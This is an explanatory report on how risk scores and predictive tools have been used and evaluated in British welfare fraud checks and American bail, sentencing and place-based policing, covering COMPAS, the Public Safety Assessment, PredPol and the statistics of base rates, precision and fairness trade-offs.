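# What failed predictive tools in policing and welfare teach about government use of AI agents

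## How does a risk score become a decision about a person?

A risk score is a number or band indicating how likely a person, family, claim or place is to have an outcome, such as a new arrest or a fraudulent benefit payment. A predictive tool is software that estimates an unknown or future outcome from patterns in past records. Courts, police forces and welfare agencies have widely adopted these tools since the 2000s, mostly to decide where to send scarce staff or whom they could safely leave alone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that more than 60% of the US population lives in a jurisdiction that uses risk scores in pretrial decisions about defendants.

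Many public bodies later gave up their systems. Researchers at the Data Justice Lab studied 61 cancelled projects in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe, according to Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022). The projects involved automated decision systems, a category that includes predictive tools and any other software that helps or replaces a human decision-maker. Governments are now starting to give casework to agents built on large language models, and much of the experience they can draw on comes from these older systems.

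The best-known cases come from four areas.

| Area | Example | Target (the recorded outcome the tool predicts) | Decision it fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing and bail | COMPAS, United States | Rearrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release a defendant before trial, and on what bail |
| Patrols and watch lists | PredPol, United States | New crime reports in a small square of the map | Where to send patrols during a shift |
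| Child-abuse screening | Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Pennsylvania | Placement in foster care, or multiple referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
| Benefit fraud | Universal Credit Advances Model, Britain | An investigator's finding that a past claim was fraudulent | Whether an official checks a request before payment |

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) identifies the targets for COMPAS and the Allegheny tool in its critique of using predictions about individuals to make decisions about them. Most such targets are proxies, meaning recorded outcomes that stand in for what the agency cares about. Allegheny County wants to prevent child maltreatment, but no database records maltreatment directly. The county has records of referrals and foster placements, and both depend partly on what neighbours, teachers and caseworkers chose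 to do.

### One request, from record to refusal

The British tool is the easiest to follow because the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which owns it, has published an account of most of the stages. Universal Credit is a benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion in total, or a little under £600 each on average.

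Before the Covid-19 pandemic, every applicant had to see a caseworker first. DWP's data protection assessment of the model notes that fraud rose when the meetings stopped. The department began using the software in 2021 (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The software is one of several controls on advances.

The model was trained on old claims that a fraud investigator had already judged fraudulent or not. The software looked for the characteristics that went with a verdict of fraud. When a new request comes in, the benefit system passes its details to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. DWP withholds most of the technical detail, including the model's design and the data behind it, saying that disclosure could hamper crime prevention.

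An agency turns a probability into a decision by setting a threshold. If R is the estimated risk and t the threshold, the agency flags a request when R is greater than t. Staff then review the flagged requests, as the legal magazine Counsel describes. An agency may set t according to its budget, which limits how many cases staff can check, or by weighing the harm of missing a fraud against the harm of troubling an honest person. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal courts, argues that this choice is normative. Data can show what each threshold would do, but somebody still has to decide which errors are worse. DWP's published record of the model gives no threshold.

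The official who receives a flagged request sees no score and does not know that the model sent it. DWP also mixes in randomly chosen requests, some of which the model rated low risk. It does this to keep officials from expecting every case in the queue to be suspect and to look for fraud that the model missed, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), its assessment of the tool's fairness. The official reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. In 2024-25, flagged requests that officials approved had a median delay of one day, compared with same-day payment for requests that no fraud control had stopped. Schofield, the department's most senior official, reported in a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), that staff had refused around 7,000 flagged requests over three years.

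A claimant whose request fails can make another, and the underlying Universal Credit claim goes ahead separately. DWP says that claimants can appeal against payment decisions in the ordinary way and that there is no separate process for the model. Such an appeal concerns the refusal. The official never saw the score, so it is hard to see how a claimant could dispute it or even know it existed.

In New Jersey, by contrast, the person making the decision sees the score. When the state all but abolished cash bail in 2017, it required judges to consider an algorithmic risk assessment but left the final decision to them. The British approach may soon extend to more claims. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of an AI model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making every decision.

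### What the error rates measure

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its tool catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 10% of the honest claims. The tool would flag 1,600 fraudulent claims and 9,800 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,400 | 88,600 | 100,000 |

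The base rate is the share of all claims that are fraudulent, here 2%. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the tool flags, 9,800 out of 98,000, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of fraudulent claims that it misses, 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 1,600 out of 11,400, or about 14%. About six in seven flagged claims are honest, even though the tool clears nine in ten honest claims, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1.

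None of this is visible in overall accuracy. The tool classifies 89.8% of the claims correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

The measures constrain one another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out the relation, in which p is the base rate:

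false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

With a base rate of 2%, a precision of 14% and a false negative rate of 20%, the formula gives the 10% false positive rate in the example. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, p. If both error rates stay the same but 20% of claims are fraudulent, precision rises to 67%. If only 0.5% are fraudulent, it falls to about 4%. The same tool can therefore work fairly well in one place and produce mostly false alarms in another. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool developed using 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions, had a similar problem. Wang and colleagues report that in some places using it, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in the development data, so its risk thresholds led to too much detention.

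A 2% base rate is roughly right for British benefits overall. Fraud accounted for 2.2% of benefit spending in 2025-26, according to DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), though the share of claims that are fraudulent may differ. The rate varies widely between benefits, from 6.8% of spending on Universal Credit to roughly zero on the State Pension. The rate for advances is unknown. Schofield told MPs that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure it.

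That gap makes DWP's headline result hard to interpret. The department reports that its model is 2.9 times more effective than a control sample, which it draws at random from both high-risk and low-risk requests. This figure is the share of the model's flags that officials confirmed as fraud, divided by the share they confirmed in the control sample. If the control sample mirrors the whole stream of requests, the matching figure in the worked example is 14% divided by 2%, or 7. A ratio of 2.9 would mean a precision just under 6% at a 2% base rate, but 58% at a 20% base rate. The ratio is good evidence that the model beats random selection, but it doesn't show how many honest people the model flags. DWP also counts a flag as correct if an official went on to refuse payment, so wrongful refusals raise the measured precision.

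Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter setting in the example catches only half of the fraud but flags only 2% of honest claims. The tool now flags 1,000 fraudulent and 1,960 honest claims, so precision rises to 34%, but it misses 1,000 frauds instead of 400. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to the people flagged, which these statistics don't measure. Flagging 9,800 honest people, as the original setting did, is a nuisance if it delays their payments by a day, but intolerable if it stops them for months or creates a debt.

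Two further measures describe the scores themselves and need no threshold. One is calibration. A tool is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the cases it scores at 30% have the outcome. If the tool in the example gave every flagged claim a score of 14% and every other claim a score of 0.5%, it would be calibrated, and an official who read the score would know that most flags were false alarms. If it instead gave the same 11,400 claims a score of 80%, the flags would be identical but the score would badly mislead the official. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies of criminal-justice tools report calibration.

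AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If we randomly draw one fraudulent and one honest claim from the example and treat the flag as the only score, the tool flags the fraudulent claim and clears the honest one 72% of the time. It treats the two alike another 26% of the time, and by convention these ties count half, which brings the AUC to 0.85. The calculation doesn't use the base rate, so the AUC would be 0.85 whether precision was 4%, 14% or 67%. A vendor who quotes the AUC therefore tells a benefit agency how well the tool ranks claims, but very little about what share of the flagged claims will be fraudulent.

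### Three kinds of system under one name

Public debate tends to call all of this "algorithms" or "AI", which runs together systems that go wrong in different ways.

A tool is predictive if its weights come from data on past outcomes, and many such tools are simple. The Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors. Its weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and are rounded to whole numbers so that staff can score a case easily. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most risk instruments in criminal justice are of this older statistical type. They found only one real-world use of more advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

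A rule-based system applies rules written by people rather than learned from data. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and demanded money back when the result did not match what the person had reported each fortnight. It did not estimate a probability of fraud, so it has no AUC. Such a system can apply its rule correctly every time and still be wrong whenever the rule does not fit the facts or the law.

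Language model agents are the newest of the three. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then trained further to follow instructions. It writes an answer by making one prediction at a time and adding each to the text before it. It becomes an agent when software lets its output trigger actions, such as searching a database, completing a form or sending an email, and feeds the results back so the model can choose its next step. An agent that reads a case file and drafts a finding need not have a single target, a score or a threshold, and an error may be a summary sentence that the file does not support.

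These categories can overlap. An agency could ask a language model for the probability that a claim is fraudulent. For that task the model would be a predictive tool, and the same base-rate arithmetic would apply. Liu and colleagues designed their framework for evaluating predictions to cover both simple regressions and generative AI. An agent could also look up an existing risk score or apply a written rule during a longer task.

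### Five ways to fail

People who call a government tool a failure may mean any of five things, and a tool can fail in one way while doing well in the others.

The most basic way a predictive tool can fail is by not predicting its target, or by doing so much less accurately than promised. The health-technology company Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for software that warns hospitals of sepsis, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 study that measured 0.63. A tool can also predict its target well but have the wrong target. Another medical product ranked patients by their expected healthcare costs to find those with the greatest need, but cost is a poor guide to need where some patients have less access to care.

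A sound prediction of the right thing may still not improve decisions. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which software suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker, but caseworkers largely ignored it. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that advising students on the basis of data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Measuring a tool's accuracy does not show whether it helps, so an evaluator has to compare what happened to people with the tool and without it.

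A tool may also be unlawful because the agency has no power to act on its output or because its use breaches privacy or discrimination law. Lawfulness is largely separate from accuracy, so a court may strike down a system that predicts well.

Finally, every tool makes some errors, and the people harmed may have no practical way to contest them. Wang and colleagues give the example of Dutch parents whom the authorities, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused of welfare fraud, often based on incorrect data. The parents' debts reached hundreds of thousands of euros, and they had no way to get the data corrected.

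## How accurate and how fair were recidivism scores?

COMPAS is the bail and sentencing tool that set off the public argument about fair risk scores. The American company Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it in the 1990s. By 2018 agencies had used it to assess more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The tool's main score estimates the risk of recidivism, or reoffending, which in practice means a new arrest.

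The software draws on 137 questions, which staff answer from criminal records or by asking the defendant. Examples in *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Most of the answers have no effect on the risk scores. The company, equivant, explained in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority describe needs, which are meant to guide services rather than predictions. According to Severson's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026), the violence score uses only five inputs: history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with work or education, current age, and age at first arrest.

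COMPAS combines the inputs into a raw score and compares it with the scores of a reference group to give a number from 1 to 10. An 8 means the person scored higher than about 70% of the reference group, not that they have an 80% chance of rearrest. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe has published which variables enter each score but keeps their weights secret, so defendants can't recompute their scores even if they know every answer on the form.

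Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial. Some agencies still use COMPAS for other purposes. The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses it to set inmates' custody levels.

### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's answer

In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica tested the Broward scores against what defendants later did. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept those assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found wrong matches in about 4%.

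ProPublica compared errors among 7,214 people whom it could follow for two years. It counted a new arrest within that time as reoffending, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. It treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (rearrested within two years) | 51% | 39% |
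| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not rearrested, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score, while white defendants who were rearrested were much more likely than black defendants who were rearrested to have had a low score. The gap in false positive rates remained when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, at 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

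Chouldechova found that, among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Differences in age and criminal record explain part of this gap. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test, because a judge who sees a medium or high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to be rearrested. That likelihood was about the same for Black and white defendants, as ProPublica's own precision figures confirm. Other critics pointed out that the scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates whatever their race. Chouldechova checked both properties in the Broward data and found that they roughly held.

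ProPublica and Northpointe largely agreed on the numbers but calculated different rates from them. ProPublica looked at what share of the people who were not rearrested had been flagged by COMPAS, while Northpointe looked at what share of the flagged people were rearrested.

A score can indicate the same risk of reoffending for two races but different risks for men and women. In Broward, 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who assumed that a woman with a score of 9 was as likely to reoffend as a man with the same score would have overestimated her risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

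### Why both sides could be right

The formula that links the error rates, introduced earlier for benefit claims, shows why a tool could pass Northpointe's test and fail ProPublica's. To derive it, let N be the number of people in a group, p the base rate, PPV the precision (or positive predictive value), and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates.

1. The group contains pN reoffenders. The tool flags all but a share FNR of them, so it makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags.
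2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, which makes pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong flags in total.
3. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. N cancels, leaving:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and the groups differ only in their base rates.

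| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Correct flags (65% of reoffenders) | 325 | 260 |
| Wrong flags | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who don't reoffend, those in group A are 50% more likely to be flagged. Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more correct flags and more wrong ones, and the wrong ones fall on a smaller number of people who don't reoffend.

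Different base rates of reoffending explain much of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If COMPAS had had the same precision (61%) and false negative rate (37%) for both racial groups as for the whole sample, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a smaller share of white reoffenders than of Black reoffenders.

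Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. The core of the argument is short. If scores are calibrated, the average score across a whole group must equal its base rate. Write x for the average score of people who do not reoffend and y for the average score of people who do. Then:

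p = (1 − p)x + py, and so p / (1 − p) = x / (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0, y is 1 and the fraction on the right is undefined. A tool that nearly meets all three conditions must either predict almost perfectly or be used on groups whose base rates are almost equal. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the result also applies to human decision-makers, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own risk estimates would not avoid the conflict.

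### What the theorem leaves open

Nobody could have equalised every measure of fairness at once, so a court has to decide which inequality matters most. That limit does not show that COMPAS was fair.

How fair a score is depends partly on what it leads to. Suppose every Broward defendant with a medium or high score had been jailed for 30 days. Black defendants who were not going to reoffend would have served 13 days on average, and their white counterparts 7. When a high score brings a penalty, the group with the higher false positive rate receives more undeserved punishment, as Chouldechova demonstrates for sentencing. If a high score instead led to a place in a treatment programme, a false positive would harm the defendant much less, and the main complaint might be that the tool missed too many white reoffenders.

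Chouldechova calculated that, if precision for black defendants matched that for white defendants, lowering their false positive rate to the white level would raise their false negative rate to about 70%. COMPAS would then miss most black reoffenders. Precision could instead be allowed to differ, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group. Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable in some cases, but two people with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race.

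A more accurate tool would ease the conflict. If precision in the worked example were 0.9 and the false negative rate 0.1, the false positive rates would be 10% and about 7%, a gap of 3 points instead of 14. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to accept a weak tool. Much of the disparity in Broward arose because COMPAS made many mistakes about both groups.

More fundamentally, the base rates themselves may be wrong, because both sides measured reoffending by arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as law-abiding may have reoffended without being caught. Recorded base rates will differ, even when behaviour does not, if police catch offenders in one group more often than in another. If 60% of people in both groups reoffended, but police arrested five in six of the reoffenders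 in group A and only two in three in group B, the recorded base rates would be 50% and 40%, as in the example above. A score could be perfectly calibrated to those records and still overstate the difference between the groups.

Nobody can tell from the Broward data how much of the 12-point gap in rearrest reflects behaviour and how much reflects policing. The risk of distortion is probably greatest for offences that police find by looking for them, such as drug offences. Dressel and Farid noted that black Americans are almost four times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for drug offences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies that predict missed court dates, which courts record themselves and which depend less on where police patrol.

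### How well did the scores predict?

The argument about race drew attention away from COMPAS's limited accuracy. COMPAS classified about 65% of ProPublica's sample correctly, while predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right 55% of the time. The violence score did worse. Only 20% of the people it marked as medium or high risk were arrested for a violent crime within two years.

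ProPublica also measured how well the recidivism score ranked people, using a statistic close to the AUC. The result was 0.64 for the three bands and 0.66 for the full ten-point scale. Northpointe had found 0.68 in its own study. All three results are below 0.70, which the company described as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy.

Other instruments are not much better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine sentencing tools, the range was 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Including smaller studies widened the range to between 0.42, which is worse than guessing, and 0.82. A typical tool therefore ranks a reoffender above a non-reoffender about two times in three. Such scores can usefully divide a large population into groups with different average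 risks, but they leave much uncertainty about any one defendant.

To compare COMPAS with human judgment, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College recruited 400 people through an online marketplace in 2018. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, which gave seven facts such as age, sex and criminal history, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Their pooled answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same 1,000 defendants, a difference that was not statistically significant. One of the simple statistical models that Dressel and Farid also fitted used only age and number of prior convictions, and it did about as well as COMPAS.

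Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, risk assessment researchers who said they had no ties to Northpointe, objected strongly in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*. They argued that the experiment had made the task too easy. Participants saw only facts that were relevant to risk, whereas a judge has to pick these out of a large and messy file. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. When Holsinger and colleagues looked at individual answers instead of pooled ones, COMPAS did slightly better than the participants, who averaged 62%.

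Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 new participants. They first repeated the original experiment and got nearly the same result: people were 64% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate. They then gave some participants no feedback, showed others ten additional facts about each person, and had others judge populations in which reoffending was much rarer.

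People did worst at predicting violent rearrest in Broward, where the base rate was 11%. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, which is no better than predicting that no one would be rearrested for violence. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they kept overestimating the risk even though the researchers had told them the base rate.

Lin and colleagues found a stronger result in another set of records, in which 9% of people returned to prison. They gave participants the fuller descriptions, without feedback, and ranked the people described by the risk that participants predicted. The riskiest half included 58% of those who returned, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R, a widely used risk questionnaire, and 80% for a simple statistical model that the researchers fitted.

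The later experiment is the better guide to courtrooms, where information is plentiful and feedback is rare, although its participants were members of the public reading tidy summaries, not judges. It also did not overturn the finding about the two-variable model. A risk tool's advantage seems to come from applying a few strong predictors consistently, and an agency can do that without buying a secret formula.

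### Moving a tool to a place with less violence

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the pretrial tool mentioned earlier whose thresholds were wrong for places with little violence. The charity Arnold Ventures paid for its development and offered it to courts across the United States as a ready-made alternative to local tools. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* says the PSA was developed using data from about 750,000 cases, half the figure Wang and colleagues give.

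Unlike COMPAS, the PSA has public weights, which *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) lists. For the risk of violence, a defendant gets two points if the current charge is violent, one more if the defendant is also 20 or younger, one for another pending charge, one for any prior conviction, and one or two for prior violent convictions. Four or more points produce a violence flag. A 30-year-old with a violent charge, another pending charge and one old theft conviction would therefore be flagged anywhere that uses the standard scoring, however rare violence is among defendants there.

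In the data used to develop the tool, 7% of people with the highest risk score for violence were arrested for a violent crime while awaiting trial. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* compared this with court figures from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Between October 2017 and December 2018, fewer than 1% of released defendants there with a violence flag were charged with a new violent crime, compared with about 0.5% of those without the flag.

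A base rate ten times lower would by itself cut a precision of 7% to about 0.7%. The flag may still pick out people whose risk is above the local average. But a threshold that marked a 7% risk in one place marks a risk below 1% in another, and a judge can't see that difference from the flag alone.

In Cook County, a rating in the highest category came with a recommendation for detention. Nearly everyone the tool rated high risk went to jail, at least until they could pay bail averaging about $6,000, and judges denied bail to about a third of them. The Appeal found a similar but smaller discrepancy for crime of any kind. Among released defendants with the top score, 24% were charged with a new offence, compared with a rearrest rate of 55% in the development data.

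These comparisons are rough. The Cook County figures count charges and the development figures count arrests, and not every arrest leads to a charge. More than half of the county's high-risk defendants were never released before their cases ended, so nobody knows what they would have done. If judges held the most dangerous people, the rate among those released would understate the risk of the whole group. Rates also varied among places that released more people. New Jersey, which released 96% of defendants, reported that 14% of those in its highest risk category were arrested for violent crimes. In Kentucky, which released 69%, the figure for flagged defendants was 3%.

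Even so, the variation is a good reason not to assume that one threshold suits every court. Local conditions also change. Text-message reminders can cut missed court dates by as much as a quarter, so a tool built on older records will overestimate the risk that defendants fail to appear. Arnold Ventures told The Appeal that the tool works the same way everywhere and that courts can account for local factors when they choose release conditions for each level of risk. But a court can do that only if it knows its own rates, and Matthew DeMichele, who led a study of the tool in Kentucky, said that many courts do not collect the necessary data.

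Multnomah County in Oregon was more cautious when it adopted the PSA in 2023. Staff calculate the violence flag but do not show it to judges, because other places had repeatedly found that it overstated the risk. Lovins and Magnuson also explain that judges there use the other scores to decide how closely to monitor people after release, not whether to detain them. A false positive in Multnomah might therefore lead to an extra phone call each week. Cook County was still giving judges PSA results in 2026, according to the Coalition to End Money Bond (2026).

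### The case for using scores anyway

Defenders of recidivism scores only have to show that the scores are better than the alternative, because courts have to judge risk with or without them. Holsinger and colleagues point to studies going back to the 1920s in which statistical predictions beat professional judgement. Chouldechova, whose theorem critics of COMPAS often cite, ends her paper by warning against abandoning data-driven tools because of bad headlines.

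The strongest evidence on bail comes from a 2018 study by Kleinberg and a different group of co-authors, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe in detail. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on past cases and estimated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers used the fact that courts assigned cases to judges at random and some judges were more lenient than others. The additional defendants whom a strict judge jailed resemble people whom a lenient judge released, and the lenient judge's records show how those people behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what they would have done.

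In the simulation, the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants facing minor charges and jail low-risk defendants facing serious ones.

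This is good evidence that judges' decisions could be improved, but weaker evidence for the tools that courts have bought. The gains depend on judges following the model, and most judges do not follow scores closely. Ashesh Rambachan's later analysis of the same data found that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting risk. Replacing judges with an algorithm only in the decisions where they erred systematically gave clearly better results. Whether replacing them in every decision was an improvement depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

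The model in the simulation was also more sophisticated than the PSA or COMPAS, and the researchers had fitted it to the kind of cases it was deciding. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the PSA's own recommendations with the decisions of judges working without it, and found that the recommendations were worse. They had a higher false positive rate for new offences and would have led to cash bail more often than necessary.

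## Did predictive policing predict crime?

COMPAS and similar tools score people whom the police have already arrested. Predictive policing starts earlier, when the police use past records to forecast crimes and try to prevent them. Some systems forecast where crime will happen, and others forecast who will be involved. The two kinds raise different problems, and researchers have tested them in different ways.

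### Boxes on a map

The most widely used place-based product in the United States was PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021. For each shift, it gave police a map of boxes, each about 500 feet (150 metres) square, where it estimated that certain crimes were most likely. Officers were supposed to patrol the boxes whenever they had time.

The method came from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. Burglaries and car thefts cluster in a similar way. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, give the formula for the rate of crime λ in box n at time t:

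λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days of crime reports. The sum covers earlier crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω determines how quickly that effect fades.

Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or one every 50 days, and θ and ω are both 0.1. A burglary yesterday would raise the rate to about 0.029, but a month later the extra risk would be almost gone. In Mohler and colleagues' trials, the software ranked every box by this rate each morning and put the top 20 for each shift on the map. Its only inputs were the type, time and place of reported crimes.

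### The Plainfield test

If officers patrol a box the software flagged and no crime follows, the software may have been wrong, or the patrol may have scared the offender away. In 2023 The Markup, an American newsroom, avoided this problem by studying Plainfield, New Jersey, where the police had bought the software but told reporters that they rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. Of the 23,760 predictions the software made between February and December 2018, only 129 coincided with a police visit. Reporters set those aside and compared the other 23,631 with the city's crime reports.

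They counted a match when a crime of the right type occurred in the right place during the right shift, and they enlarged the boxes slightly to be generous. For robbery and aggravated assault, which the software forecast together, 32 of 5,722 predictions (0.6%) matched a report. Of its 10,141 burglary predictions, 0.1% matched, and it anticipated eight of the city's 116 reported burglaries. Across all the types of crime it forecast, it anticipated 34 of 336 reports, or 10%. The Markup judged this slightly better than picking locations at random.

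Even an excellent forecast would have had a low success rate, because crime is rare and the software marked so many boxes. Plainfield recorded only 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in the period. If the software had predicted every one of them, with the same overlap between boxes, its success rate would still have been only about 4%.

Police also have to patrol somewhere, so if one block has a 0.6% chance of a robbery during a shift and another has a 0.1% chance, it makes sense to patrol the first, even though no robbery will happen there on most days. The fair test is to compare the software's predictions with the boxes that police would have chosen anyway, using an ordinary hot-spot map of where recent crimes have clustered. The Markup did not make that comparison, though it quoted a police chief in Elgin, Illinois, who had written that many officers thought their own predictions were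 similar to the software's.

### Trials against ordinary crime maps

PredPol's developers compared it with crime analysts in Los Angeles and in the English county of Kent. Each day the software and an analyst separately chose 20 boxes per shift. To measure accuracy, Mohler and colleagues counted the crimes in boxes that officers had not been told to patrol. They also calculated how many crimes a simple map of crimes from the previous three or seven days would have predicted.

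| Share of crimes inside the boxes | Southwest, Los Angeles | Maidstone, Kent | Sevenoaks, Kent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random boxes | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Three-day map | 1.8% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Seven-day map | 2.9% | 6.2% | 3.5% |
| Analyst | 2.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| PredPol's model | 4.7% | 9.8% | 6.8% |

The model predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did, even though nearly all of its predictions were wrong. At most about 1% of its boxes in Southwest contained a crime, not much more than the 0.6% for robbery and assault in Plainfield.

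It is less clear how much of this advantage came from sophisticated forecasting. The simple maps used a week of data at most, while the model used a year. The model's boxes also moved very little, with 97% in the same place the next day and 62% still there a month later. It may mostly have found places where crime is always high, which a plain map of the past year would also show. Mohler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which statistical models beat such long-term maps, but their own trial did not include a long-term map.

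Better forecasts matter only if they help officers prevent crime. The developers tested this in three Los Angeles police divisions over 510 days. Each day, they randomly gave officers either the software's map or the analyst's. The maps looked identical, and officers did not know there were two kinds.

The main published result is a 7.4% reduction in crime, or 4.3 fewer crimes per division per week. That figure compares patrolling the software's boxes for an average amount of time with not patrolling them at all, so it does not measure the software's advantage over the analyst. The estimated effect of patrolling the analyst's boxes was about half as large and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

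The researchers randomised the maps but not the time officers spent in the boxes. Officers patrolled the boxes when they had no calls to answer. Days with more crime would tend to leave them less time to patrol, so crime would be lower on days with more patrols even if the patrols prevented nothing.

Comparing the days directly avoids this problem, and it shows very little difference in crime. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 of the targeted crimes on 62 days with the software's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. In North Hollywood, the averages were 8.7 and 8.9 crimes a day. The developers' estimates imply a difference of about 0.3 crimes a day, which could easily go undetected in samples of this size. The trial is fairly good evidence that the software predicted crime better than the analysts, but weak evidence that using it prevented more crime. Five of the paper's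 seven authors disclosed that they were founders or advisers of PredPol.

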